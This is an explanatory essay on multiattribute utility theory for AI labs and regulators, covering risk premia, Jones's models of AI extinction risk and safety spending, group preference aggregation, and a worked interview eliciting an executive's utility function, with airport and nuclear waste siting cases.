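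The lab whose utility for x incidents is 1 − (x/10)² could dislike the toss between zero and seven incidents for either of two reasons. If its value function v is also 1 − (x/10)², its relative risk attitude is neutral, and it dislikes the toss only because it considers each additional incident worse than the one before. If it considers every incident equally bad, so that v = 1 − x/10, then its utility is u = 2v − v², a concave function of v, and it dislikes the toss because it is averse to gambling itself. The lab would make the same choices between gambles on incidents in both cases, so telling them apart relies on people's reports of how strongly they feel, which skeptics doubt people can give reliably.

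This separation also suggests where correlation aversion comes from. Suppose v is a weighted sum of incidents and delay, and u = φ(v) for some increasing function φ. The cross-derivative of u is then φ″(v) times the product of the two slopes of v. For two good or two bad attributes, the slopes have the same sign, so a concave φ makes the person correlation-averse. If the weights are equal, the mixed toss gives the same middle value whichever way the coin falls, while the all-or-nothing toss gives either the highest value or the lowest. Andersen and colleagues use a function of this kind for payments at two dates. They add up the discounted utilities, raise the total to the power 1 − η, and divide by 1 − η. A positive η gives correlation aversion, and η = 0 gives the usual additive model.

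### Why there is no single risk premium

For one attribute, the risk premium is the gap between a gamble's average outcome and its certainty equivalent, the sure outcome that is exactly as good as the gamble. If a lab finds a gamble averaging 3.5 incidents as bad as 4.95 incidents for certain, its risk premium is 1.45 incidents. With two attributes, the same gamble can have many certainty equivalents.

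Give the established company straight-line utilities for both attributes, so that it is risk-neutral about each one alone. The all-or-nothing toss averages five incidents and six months, and has an expected utility of 0.50. All the following sure outcomes have a utility of 0.50 too:

- 5.83 incidents and six months;
- five incidents and 7.5 months;
- ten incidents and no delay;
- 2.86 incidents and twelve months.

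The premium is 0.83 incidents or 1.5 months when measured from the average outcome. With incidents fixed at zero, there is no premium in months, because no delay within the range would make the launch as bad as the toss. Keeney defined a conditional risk premium for one attribute with the others held fixed, which solves the problem by requiring the analyst to state the fixed levels.

The premium also depends on which uncertainties the lab can remove. Finkelshtain and Chalfant consider a person whose income is uncertain along with other things, such as health. For small risks, they divide the premium for removing all the uncertainty into three parts:

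1. the premium for removing the income risk when nothing else is uncertain;
2. the premium for breaking the link between income and the other attributes;
3. the premium for removing the other risks when income is certain.

Insurance on income alone is worth the sum of parts 1 and 2. Part 2 is negative when income tends to be high when it is most useful, and part 2 can outweigh part 1. A lab with an ordinary aversion to income risk might then refuse free insurance on its income. For example, if income rises after serious incidents, when the lab most needs money for repairs, stabilising income would remove a useful hedge.

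Finkelshtain and Chalfant show that a person dislikes every income risk, whatever other risks accompany it, only if the person is risk-averse about income in the ordinary sense and the value of an extra dollar does not depend on the other attributes. If income varies independently of the other attributes, ordinary risk aversion is enough.

### How curvature changes the acceptable risk of extinction

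The economist Charles Jones has shown how much an assumed utility function can matter for AI policy. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers a society that can use AI to raise consumption but might become extinct as a result. The utility of a year of life with consumption c is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

Extinction has a utility of zero, ū is a constant that makes life better than death, and γ controls how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. Jones sets ū so that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or about six times average annual US consumption of about $40,000. Survival and consumption are complements in this model because consumption has no value after extinction.

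In the simpler version of the model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. Society should stop using AI when a year of life has become worth ten years of consumption, the ratio of 10% to 1%. If γ = 1, this takes 40 years, consumption grows 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. If γ = 2, it takes 4.5 years, consumption rises by 57%, and the total risk is 4%. If the annual chance of extinction is 2%, the ratio is only five. A year of life is already worth six years of consumption at the start, so society should never start using AI, for either value of γ.

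The difference arises because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1 but not when γ = 1. With γ = 2, today's utility is 6, and even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7.

In Jones's second version, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth accepting.

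| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Longer lives can greatly raise the acceptable risk of extinction, even when further consumption gains have almost no value. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With future years discounted at 1%, expected lifetime rises from 50 to about 67 years, and this gain alone would justify a 25% risk of extinction. Jones finds that, with γ at 2 or 3 and infinite consumption, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk to about 3% or less if the death rate is unchanged, but raises it above 90% if AI halves the death rate.

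People in the same society could also disagree about whether to use AI. When γ = 2, a year of life is worth six years of consumption to someone with average US consumption, but only 2.5 years to someone who consumes half as much. The poorer person should favour using AI even at the 2% annual risk that leads the average person to refuse.

### Objections to the growth model

Jones describes the annual extinction risks in his simple model as "completely made up", but the best policy depends heavily on them. At γ = 1, it falls from 40 years of AI use to none when the risk rises from 1% to 2%. A regulator who knew its own γ exactly would therefore still need a good estimate of the risk.

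It is also unclear what γ measures. A high γ could mean that people dislike gambling or that they gain little from being richer, a distinction drawn by Dyer and Sarin. In a model that adds up utility over time, γ also determines how willing people are to move consumption between years. Andersen and colleagues criticise using one parameter for both risk and timing because people's attitudes to the two can differ. Applying a γ measured from small financial gambles to extinction would therefore require strong assumptions.

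The model compares adopting AI with never adopting it, although Jones acknowledges that safety research might lower the risk and that waiting for this research might be best. Leaving out delay is a serious omission for labs and regulators, because it is one of their main options. A 4% risk could be acceptable if the only alternative were to give up AI forever, but reckless if two years of safety research would halve it.

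The most important objection is that Jones ignores whether deaths are correlated. He counts a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same chance of dying. Adding up utility across people amounts to additive independence, with people in place of attributes. Many people think extinction is worse because all the deaths occur together, and Jones accepts that this view could lower the limits on acceptable risk. The objection would matter especially for the 25–30% risks that longer lives seem to justify.

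### Spending to reduce the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI development goes ahead and asks how much consumption people should give up to make it safer. If they spend x, the chance of extinction at the end of the period is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx),

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that spending could remove, N is the number of people, and α measures how well the spending works. People choose x to maximise

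u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))βV,

where y is income, V is the value of their remaining lives and β discounts it to the present.

In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. Jones values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption, and gives no weight to future generations. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best level falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation the size of today's population. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, it averages 8.1% but is zero in a third of them. Jones keeps the curvature of utility at 2 throughout, so these differences come from beliefs about the danger, the effectiveness of spending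 and the value of lives.

The percentages in this March 2025 draft may be unreliable, because the calculation appears to mix units by treating ten years of spending as one year's cost. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years' income and reduces the risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones values the life that remains after the decade at a discounted total of roughly 120 years of consumption, so the reduction is worth about 0.4 years' income. If costs and benefits are both measured in years of income, the first dollar spent in the baseline returns about 42 cents, and the optimal amount to spend is zero.

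Spending is worthwhile again at higher estimates of the risk. At 5%, the first dollar returns about $2.10. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also use standard cost-benefit analysis, without relying on the value of future generations, to argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

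## Theory: from individual members to a lab or a regulator

Jones's models treat society as one person with one utility function. A lab or a regulator consists of many people who disagree, so an analyst who wants to measure its risk attitude has to decide whose preferences count and how to combine them.

### Whose preferences count

*Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes* (Smith, 2004) describes three approaches to determining a company's risk preferences. Some analysts interview the manager making the decision. Others help senior executives write down one utility function for the whole company, which employees and investors accept by choosing to join. Finance theorists usually argue that a company should serve its shareholders, and the courts have generally agreed.

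These approaches can give very different answers. Analysts often describe attitudes to money with the exponential utility function −e^(−x/R), where R is the risk tolerance coefficient. R is roughly the largest amount for which a person would accept a coin toss between winning R and losing half of R. An investor with a coefficient of $100,000 who holds $10,000 of shares in a $10 billion company owns a millionth of it, so when it loses $1 billion, she loses $1,000. She would like the company to act as if its coefficient were a million times hers, or $100 billion. A manager whose whole wealth is in the company, and whose coefficient is a sixth of that wealth, would want the company's coefficient to be a sixth of its value, or about $1.7 billion. Smith argues that the manager has a duty to set his personal stake aside.

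This argument suits ordinary business risks better than catastrophes. Smith assumes the company's gambles are independent of the other risks its shareholders face. An AI catastrophe could ruin their other investments or kill them, so owning only a few shares would not protect them. Smith also leaves out employees and creditors because contracts and the law protect them, but people harmed by a lab's model may have no contract with the lab.

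A regulator has no shareholders. Its officials act for the public, but they may be more cautious than the public would like if they would lose their jobs over an accident and not over a needless delay. An interview can reveal such differences, but it can't determine whose view should prevail, because that depends on who has authority over the decision.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose the board has this authority, and its two directors disagree about how bad a coin toss between zero and seven incidents would be. The cautious director considers it as bad as 4.95 sure incidents, and the bold director as bad as 1.75. If the board respects unanimous preferences, its certainty equivalent must lie between these figures. For example, both directors would prefer the toss to six sure incidents, so the board must too. Smith proves the same result for shareholders and money, and shows that the range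 can't be narrowed without further assumptions.

John Harsanyi supplied such assumptions in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Mongin and Pivato (2016), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out the premises of his theorem:

- Each member's preferences between lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
- The organisation's preferences satisfy them too.
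- The organisation respects unanimity, also called the Pareto principle. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the organisation. If some members prefer one lottery and nobody prefers the other, the organisation prefers it too.

Everyone must also accept the same probabilities. The organisation's utility function is then a weighted sum of the members' functions:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b, with positive weights.

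If two lotteries give each member the same expected utility, every member is indifferent between them, so the organisation must be too. Its utility can therefore depend only on the members' expected utilities. If a fair coin decides which of two lotteries the organisation faces, each member's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities from the two lotteries. The same must be true of the organisation, because it also follows expected utility theory. With a biased coin, the averages are weighted by the coin's probabilities. Only a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities plus a constant preserves all these averages, so the organisation's utility must take that form. The second half of the unanimity premise allows the weights to be positive.

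The board's certainty equivalent is 3.17 incidents if the directors have equal weights and the curves given earlier for these two attitudes, 1 − (x/10)² and 1 − √(x/10). The average of the directors' own certainty equivalents is 3.35, which differs because the theorem averages utilities. The board's certainty equivalent rises to 4.13 if the cautious director has three-quarters of the weight and falls to 2.32 if she has one-quarter. A risk-neutral board's would be 3.5, so the weights determine whether the board is risk-averse.

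### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not determine the weights. Each director's utility scale has an arbitrary unit, and if both scales run from 0 to 1, the change from ten incidents to none is treated as equally important to both directors. If it matters twice as much to the cautious director, the analyst might double her scale, which has the same effect as giving her two-thirds of the weight. The analyst can't tell from her choices between gambles whether this is right. *Foundations for group decision analysis* (2013) bases the weights on this comparison between people and on each member's relative importance or power. A board could use its voting rules to settle how much power each director has, but it would still have to compare the directors' scales.

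Amartya Sen questioned whether these utilities measure how strongly people feel or how well off they are, since preferences between gambles need not show either. Dyer and Sarin's distinction between strength of preference and risk attitude implies the same. Mongin and Pivato reply that additional assumptions can give the utilities this meaning, but that each set of assumptions needs its own defence.

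The unanimity premise can also require a regulator to treat extinction as no worse than the same expected number of separate deaths, as Jones's model does. Citizens who care only about their own survival would all prefer a 9% chance that everyone dies to the certain death of a randomly chosen tenth of the population. A regulator that considers extinction worse might choose the certain deaths, but it would then overrule every citizen. The conflict may disappear if citizens also care whether humanity survives, because their utility functions would then include this concern. Surveys can help establish how much they care.

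Peter Diamond objected that the theorem also ignores fairness. Suppose a regulator has to expose one of two similar towns to a hazard. If it ranks its options by an equally weighted sum of utilities, it will be indifferent between always choosing the same town and tossing a coin, though many people would consider the coin toss fairer.

### When members disagree about the facts

It is a strong assumption that people who work on AI share the same probabilities. Suppose two directors, Asha and Ben, have to decide whether to launch a model that will provoke a political reaction. The government will either regulate the industry strictly, causing fewer incidents but longer delays for later models, or leave it alone, causing more incidents but shorter delays. Asha cares mainly about incidents and Ben mainly about delay. Both assign a utility of 0 to not launching.

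| | Asha | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of strict regulation | 1 | −5 |
| Utility of no regulation | −5 | 1 |
| Probability of strict regulation, in their view | 90% | 10% |
| Expected utility of launching | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Asha and Ben both vote to launch, Asha because she expects regulation and Ben because he expects none. Whatever the government does, one of them will gain 1 and the other will lose 5. If they agreed on any probability of regulation, at least one of them would vote against the launch.

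The utilities come from an example in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004). In the example, two gentlemen agree to a duel because each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Philippe Mongin called such agreement "spurious unanimity".

An obvious response is to average the directors' beliefs and utilities separately. Their average probability of regulation is 50%, and their average utility from launching is −2 whether or not regulation follows. The launch therefore has an expected utility of −2, so the board should reject it, even though both directors voted for it.

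Could another formula respect both the vote and expected utility theory? Unanimity again makes the board's expected utility a weighted sum of the directors' expected utilities, but each director now uses different probabilities. Write A and B for Asha's and Ben's utility functions, r for the outcome with regulation and n for the outcome without it. With equal weights, launching is worth

½ · [0.9A(r) + 0.1B(r)] + ½ · [0.1A(n) + 0.9B(n)].

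Asha's utility counts nine times as much as Ben's if the government regulates, and a ninth as much if it doesn't. The board would therefore trade incidents against delay differently in the two cases, so it would not have a single utility function. It could have one if the directors had the same beliefs or the same utilities, or if one director had all the weight.

Mongin proved a general version of this result in 1995, using Leonard Savage's theory, which infers people's probabilities from their choices. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, had reached a similar conclusion. They assumed that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on their values, that the group adopts any belief all its members share, and that it never chooses an option when another would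 be better for some members and worse for none. Only a dictatorial rule for beliefs meets these conditions. Mongin and Pivato report that the impossibility remains under theories much weaker than expected utility theory, as long as an option that is better whatever happens counts as better overall.

### Two ways out

Gilboa and colleagues weaken the unanimity condition by requiring the group to respect unanimity only about lotteries whose probabilities every member accepts. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' functions, and its beliefs must be a weighted average of theirs. With equal weights, the board refuses to launch. They claim that the gentlemen's agreement gives society no reason to approve of the duel, but not that the duel shouldn't take place. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Billot and Qu, 2021) instead limits unanimity to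 beliefs that society finds reasonable.

However, averaging beliefs can discard information. Mongin and Pivato give an example that is easy to adapt to an AI incident investigation. Two engineers both start with probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49% for three possible causes. One engineer then finds evidence that rules out the third cause, and the other finds evidence that rules out the first. Each now gives the second cause a probability of only 4%, so their average is also 4%. If they had shared their evidence, they would have known that the second cause was the right one.

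*A theorem for Bayesian group decisions* (Keeney and Nau, 2011) assumes that each member follows expected utility theory but doesn't assume that the group does. It treats the members' expected utilities as the group's attributes and imposes a utility independence condition on them. The group's score for an option is then a weighted average of the members' expected utilities, with weights that the group chooses. Under this rule the board launches, because both directors' expected utilities are 0.4.

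Both solutions reduce to Harsanyi's weighted sum when everyone accepts the stated probabilities, so an analyst can still use lotteries with stated probabilities to measure an organisation's risk attitude. The solutions differ on real launches, where members disagree about what will happen. For safety decisions, it seems better for members to share their evidence and then follow Gilboa and colleagues, because a unanimous vote is not very reassuring if it depends on contradictory forecasts.

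### Sharing money and sharing harm

So far, every member has faced the same outcome. Members can divide money, however, and Robert Wilson's theory of syndicates (1968) covers groups that share money risks efficiently. If three partners have exponential utility functions with risk tolerances of $10 million, $20 million and $30 million, together they should act like one person with a risk tolerance of $60 million.

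To do this, they take shares of a sixth, a third and a half, in proportion to their coefficients. If the group faces a coin toss between winning $60 million and losing $30 million, the most cautious partner stands to win $10 million or lose $5 million. The other two stand to win $20 million or lose $10 million, and to win $30 million or lose $15 million. By the rule of thumb above, each partner is just about willing to accept. If they split the gamble equally, the most cautious partner would stand to win $20 million or lose $10 million, and would refuse.

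More generally, a partner with share s and coefficient R has a risk premium of about s²σ²/2R, where σ² is the variance of the whole gamble. The partners' total premium is smallest when their shares are proportional to their coefficients. It then equals

σ² / [2(R₁ + R₂ + R₃)],

which is the premium for one person whose coefficient is the sum of theirs.

With exponential utility functions, the coefficients add up for gambles of any size. With other functions, this works only for small gambles, though the error for larger ones may be slight. Smith considers three shareholders, two of whom do not have exponential functions, with coefficients of $2 million, $3.33 million and $3 million. If each owns a third of a coin toss for $5 million or nothing, the values they would like the company to put on it range from $1.994 million to $2.202 million. After they trade shares, the range narrows to $2.146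 million to $2.148 million.

Money also makes differences in belief easier to handle, because members can bet with one another. In a special case, *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* finds that a syndicate acts like one person whose risk preferences and probabilities combine those of its members. *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) corrects Wilson's main result for members with different beliefs. It shows that linear contracts, which give each member a fixed amount plus a fixed fraction of the total, are sufficient but not necessary for a syndicate to exist.

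Members' coefficients can't be added together when a harm can't be divided among them. If a disaster would disgrace all three partners, adding a fourth would not reduce anyone's disgrace. Suppose each partner considered the disgrace as bad as personally losing the whole sum. A group that respected unanimity would then have a coefficient between $10 million and $30 million, instead of $60 million.

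No partner's share includes harms to outsiders. If a lab doubles the number of its investors and the new ones have the same coefficient as the old, the sum doubles and the lab can take bigger gambles with its money, but the people an incident would injure are no safer. Legal liability can turn some of their losses into costs that the investors share, but it can't reverse deaths or make a lab pay more than it has.

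### Averaging, discussion or a mandate

An analyst can interview the members separately and average their utility functions. Averaging makes the weights explicit, but members who know how the analyst will use their answers may exaggerate. Dulam and colleagues point out that a simple average can hide differences within a group and gives every answer equal weight. Unequal weights can correct this, for example by giving people in a flood zone more influence over a flood plan.

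Averaging can also break the independence conditions that keep interviews short. Suppose each director's utility is a curve for incidents multiplied by a curve for delay. At a delay that Ben considers disastrous, his utility is close to zero however many incidents occur, so the average depends almost entirely on Asha's curve for incidents. With no delay, the average depends on both directors' curves. The board's attitude to gambles on incidents may therefore change with the delay, although neither director's does. Additive functions avoid this problem because their average is also additive.

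The analyst can also put the questions to the whole group and elicit one function from the discussion. The engineers in the example would find the cause this way, and members can correct each other's misunderstandings of the gambles. Smith describes a management team that became comfortable with less cautious policies after a long discussion of the available capital and the possibility of "playing the odds". But the answers may also reflect who has the highest rank or talks the most, which studies of real committees can test. Dulam and colleagues think deliberation could represent a community more accurately than a simple average, but describe such methods as still "in their infancy".

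The analyst can also ask the person accountable for the decision, such as the chief executive or the head of an agency, which option their mandate requires. One person is then responsible for the answers, and the analyst doesn't have to weight everyone else's. However, mandates rarely specify how many months of delay are worth one fewer incident, so the respondent has to use their own judgment, which personal incentives may influence. Smith notes that pay schemes designed to motivate managters can make them too cautious from the shareholders' point of view. The analyst can check for individual differences by asking two senior people to interpret the same mandate separately. If their answers differ widely, they mostly reflect the individuals rather than the mandate.

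For a regulator, the mandate is probably the best starting point, because the agency's authority comes from the law and not from its staff's average preference. A lab's declared risk policy is a weaker basis for its decisions about public safety. Investors and employees can accept the policy by joining, or leave if they dislike it, but most of the people a catastrophe would harm never had that choice.

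## Interviews: eliciting one decision-maker's utility function step by step

Once a lab has decided who should answer for it, an analyst can work out that person's utility function in an interview:

1. Choose the attributes and a range for each.
2. Test the independence conditions.
3. Elicit a utility curve for each attribute.
4. Elicit the scaling constants.
5. Solve for the interaction constant, K.
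6. Check the answers against one another.
7. Tell the respondent what the answers imply, and let her revise them.

The Department of Energy's *A Methodology for Aiding Repository Siting Decisions* (1985) describes a similar procedure that US officials used to compare nuclear waste sites. In this section, the respondent is the chief executive of the established company described earlier, who must choose between programmes A and B.

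### Preparing the interview

The interviewer has to define "serious incident" before asking the executive how bad ten of them would be, because the term could mean a leaked database or a death. The ranges should cover every outcome the options could produce, here 0 to 10 incidents and 0 to 12 months.

Some attributes have no natural unit, so the analyst has to construct a scale for them. The Department of Energy (1986) rated the visual impact of a waste site on a scale of seven levels, defined by the number of major and minor effects on the landscape. Its specialists judged a major effect ten times as significant as a minor one. An AI lab could build a similar scale for damage to public trust.

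The department also separated forecasts from preferences. Six panels of technical specialists estimated what would happen at each site, while four senior managers stated the trade-offs, and neither group knew the other's answers. A lab could do the same by interviewing the executive before she sees the safety team's forecasts. She would then find it harder to adjust her answers to favour a programme she already likes.

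The executive may refuse to answer. Gregory (2002), in *Incorporating Value Trade-offs into Community-Based Environmental Risk Decisions*, explains that people can be deeply offended when asked to trade something they hold sacred, such as children's health, against money. Others give a number that means little, because they would give the same one for a harm a hundred times larger. Gregory recommends raising the discomfort openly and getting permission before asking such questions. If the executive still refuses to compare deaths with months of delay, the analyst should record the refusal and not invent a trade-off for her.

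### Asking about incidents

The interviewer asks the executive to assume that the model launches on time, then says, "A plan has an even chance of leading to zero or ten serious incidents. How many serious incidents, if they were certain to happen, would be exactly as bad as that plan?"

This is a certainty-equivalent question. Few people can name a figure straight away, so the interviewer narrows it down with a series of choices. The executive would rather have three incidents for certain than take the gamble, but would take the gamble over nine. She also prefers six to the gamble, and the gamble to seven, so the interviewer records 6.5.

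She gives the same answer with a twelve-month delay. She is also indifferent between a certain six-month delay and an even chance of no delay or a twelve-month delay, whether there are no incidents or ten. Incidents and delay therefore pass the tests for utility independence. Since she prefers the mixed toss to the all-or-nothing toss, the interviewer uses the multiplicative form.

The interviewer could have asked about incidents in three other ways. One is a probability-equivalent question, which varies the odds, as in the procedure Abbas describes: "You can have seven incidents for certain, or a gamble that gives either none or ten. How likely would 'none' have to be for the gamble to be just as good?" If the executive is consistent with her earlier answer, she should say about 44%, which is the utility of seven incidents. This kind of question also suits constructed scales, which may have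 nothing between adjacent levels for her to name.

Both kinds of question compare a gamble with a sure thing, and people often give certainty extra weight. Mark McCord and Richard de Neufville proposed lottery-equivalent questions in 1986 to avoid this. The interviewer makes both options uncertain: "Plan one gives an even chance of seven incidents or ten. Plan two gives some chance of none, and otherwise ten. What chance of none would make the two plans equally good?" Ten incidents have a utility of zero and no incidents have a utility of 100%, so plan one is worth half the utility of seven incidents, and plan two is worth its chance of none. If the answer is 22%, seven incidents have a utility of 44%.

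Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe introduced the trade-off method in 1996 for people who distort probabilities or don't know them. It can use a real uncertainty, such as whether hackers steal the model: "Under plan one, there are ten incidents if hackers steal the model and none if they don't. Under plan two, there are nine if they steal it. How many incidents could plan two cause without a theft before it became as bad as plan one?" Call the answer x₁. The interviewer then replaces "none" in plan one with x₁ and asks the question again to get x₂. If p is the chance of theft, the two answers mean that

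(1 − p) · [u(0) − u(x₁)] = p · [u(9) − u(10)]

(1 − p) · [u(x₁) − u(x₂)] = p · [u(9) − u(10)].

The right-hand sides are identical, so going from none to x₁ must be exactly as bad as going from x₁ to x₂, whatever p is. If the executive thinks theft has a 50% chance, the answers that match her curve are about 2.8, 4.9, 6.5, 7.8 and 9.0 incidents. But each answer becomes part of the next question, so an early mistake affects every later answer.

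Certainty-equivalent questions are probably the easiest place to start with a busy executive. The interviewer can then add one or two lottery-equivalent questions to check whether offering a sure outcome is distorting the answers.

The Department of Energy's 1985 procedure also included the midpoint method, in which the decision-maker names the level that lies halfway between two others in desirability. This question involves no gamble, so it gives only a value function and can't replace the other questions.

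### Solving the example

The exponential curve is convenient because one question determines it. With utility 1 at no incidents and 0 at ten, its formula is

u₁(x) = (e^(10c) − e^(cx)) / (e^(10c) − 1).

The executive's answer means that u₁(6.5) = ½, so

e^(6.5c) = (e^(10c) + 1) / 2.

Trial and error gives c ≈ 0.128, where both sides are about 2.30. The utilities that the choice requires are

u₁(1) = (3.597 − 1.137) / 2.597 ≈ 0.947

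u₁(7) = (3.597 − 2.450) / 2.597 ≈ 0.442.

The executive was risk-neutral about delay, so the utility curve for delay is a straight line, u₂(y) = 1 − y/12, and a four-month delay has a utility of 0.667.

Two probability questions give the scaling constants. The interviewer says: "Plan A will cause no incidents but delay the launch by twelve months. Plan B has some chance of causing no incidents and no delay; otherwise, it causes ten incidents and a twelve-month delay. What chance of the better outcome would make Plan B as good as Plan A?" The executive says 70%, so k₁ = 0.7. The interviewer then changes Plan A to ten incidents with no delay and repeats the question. The executive says 50%, so k₂ = 0.5.

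These are the established company's constants from earlier, so K = (1 − 0.7 − 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5) ≈ −0.571. Since Kk₁k₂ = −0.2, her utility function is

u = 0.7u₁ + 0.5u₂ − 0.2u₁u₂.

For programme A, with one incident and four months of delay,

u = 0.7(0.947) + 0.5(0.667) − 0.2(0.947)(0.667) ≈ 0.663 + 0.333 − 0.126 = 0.870.

Programme B has a utility of 1 if there are no incidents. If there are seven,

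u = 0.7(0.442) + 0.5(1) − 0.2(0.442)(1) ≈ 0.309 + 0.5 − 0.088 = 0.721.

B's expected utility is therefore (1 + 0.721)/2 ≈ 0.860, and the executive should choose A.

If the analyst had assumed an additive function without testing it, keeping the 7 to 5 ratio would have given weights of 0.583 and 0.417, and B would have scored higher.

| | u₁ | u₂ | Multiplicative | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
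| A: 1 incident, 4 months | 0.947 | 0.667 | 0.870 | 0.830 |
| B: no incidents, no delay | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: 7 incidents, no delay | 0.442 | 1 | 0.721 | 0.674 |
| B: expected utility | | | 0.860 | 0.837 |

The reversal comes from how the two functions rate A, not from B's riskiness. B is a gamble on incidents alone, and under both functions it is as bad as 4.26 certain incidents with no delay. A is as bad as 4.03 such incidents under the multiplicative function and 4.39 under the additive one. The additive function gives each month of delay the same weight however many incidents there are, while the multiplicative function gives delay less weight when there are few incidents, and A has only one.

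### Checking the answers with the executive

The analyst can test this explanation by asking how many incidents with no delay would be as bad as one incident with a four-month delay. An answer of four supports the multiplicative function and choosing A. The analyst can also check the mixed toss. Its expected utility is 0.60, so the executive should be indifferent between it and a 60% chance of the best outcome with a 40% chance of the worst. To check the shape of the incident curve, the analyst can ask what certain number of incidents would be as bad as an even chance of none or seven. The curve implies an answer between four and five.

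Translating the function back into plain statements also helps. The executive's answers imply that a year's delay with no incidents is as bad as about 7.3 incidents with no delay. They also imply that a first incident is barely worse than a month's delay, since the incident lowers utility by 0.026 and the month by 0.025. Some executives would accept that, but others would say they would happily wait several months to prevent a serious incident. The interviewer should then go back to the questions about scaling constants. Changing an answer at this stage is a normal part of the method.

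The analyst should then try slightly different answers. A leads B by only 0.01, equivalent to a one-percentage-point higher chance of the best outcome. B would have scored higher if the executive had said 55% instead of 50% for the second constant, or if her certainty equivalent had been 7.2 incidents instead of 6.5, even though 7.2 shows more aversion to gambles on incidents. With the constants unchanged, a more sharply bent curve makes the first few incidents less serious relative to a month of delay, and this counts against A more than the added risk aversion counts against B. People can't usually answer such questions to within a few percentage points. The interview therefore shows that the executive finds A and B about equally good, and that a better forecast of incidents would help her more than calculating utility to another decimal place.

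### Mexico City's airport

Officials in Mexico gave answers with the same pattern in the early 1970s. Keeney and de Neufville worked with the Ministry of Public Works, which had to decide whether to expand Mexico City's existing airport or build one at Zumpango, north of the city. The officials' preferences led to a multiplicative function over six attributes, with these scaling constants:

| Attribute | Scaling constant |
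|---|---|
| Capacity, in flights per hour | 0.60 |
| Cost | 0.48 |
| People killed or seriously injured per accident | 0.35 |
| People displaced by construction | 0.18 |
| People exposed to high noise | 0.18 |
| Travel time to the airport | 0.10 |

The constants add up to 1.89, so K must be negative, and solving the equation gives about −0.88. An airport that did well on capacity and cost could therefore be almost as good as one that did well on everything, while a plan that might fail on every attribute at once was especially unattractive.

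The ministry had favoured moving all flights to Zumpango at once. After the analysis, it recommended developing the new site in stages, which left room to respond to changes in demand and cost. The government did not build the airport in that decade, so the analysis mainly affected the ministry's advice. The effect of the utility function is also hard to separate from the effect of considering staged plans at all.

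### Choosing sites for nuclear waste

The US Department of Energy used the method for a decision closer to those of an AI regulator, because the decision involved weighing deaths against money under great uncertainty. A 1982 law required the department to nominate at least five sites for the country's first permanent store of highly radioactive waste, and then to recommend three for detailed study, which would include digging shafts. *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites for the Disposal of Nuclear Waste* (Merkhofer and Keeney, 1987) put the cost of this study at up to $1 billion per site.

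The department had first ranked the sites with three simpler methods. Reviewers criticised two of them for lacking a firm theoretical basis and the department for not following the formal procedure for the third. The department responded with a full utility analysis, in which the four managers answered questions about fourteen attributes of the period before the store is sealed. The last column of the table is derived from the ranges and the trade-offs.

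| Attributes | Range | What the managers would pay | Scaling constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the store | $4–19 billion | – | 0.75 |
| Cost of transport | $0.2–4.2 billion | $1 to save $1 | 0.20 |
| Social and economic disruption | 5-level scale | $500 million to remove the worst level | 0.025 |
| Deaths (8 attributes) | 0–150 workers, 0–50 members of the public | $1 million per worker, $4 million per member of the public | 0.0175 in total |
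| Visual, archaeological and biological damage (3 attributes) | 6- or 7-level scales | $100 million, $20 million and $30 million to remove the worst levels | 0.0075 in total |

The two costs have 95% of the total weight because their ranges are so wide. The worst case for deaths, 150 workers and 50 members of the public, equals $350 million at the managers' rates, while the costs could vary by $19 billion. The weights therefore do not show that the managers thought money more important than lives.

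The managers were risk-neutral on every attribute that they tested with gambles. They considered ten public deaths in transport accidents exactly as bad as an even chance of none or twenty, and they gave the same answer whatever the other attributes were. They also said that going from none to ten deaths was as significant as going from ten to twenty, so they were not averse to gambling itself. Finally, they were indifferent between these coin tosses:

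- ten workers and twenty members of the public die, or nobody dies;
- only the ten workers die, or only the twenty members of the public die.

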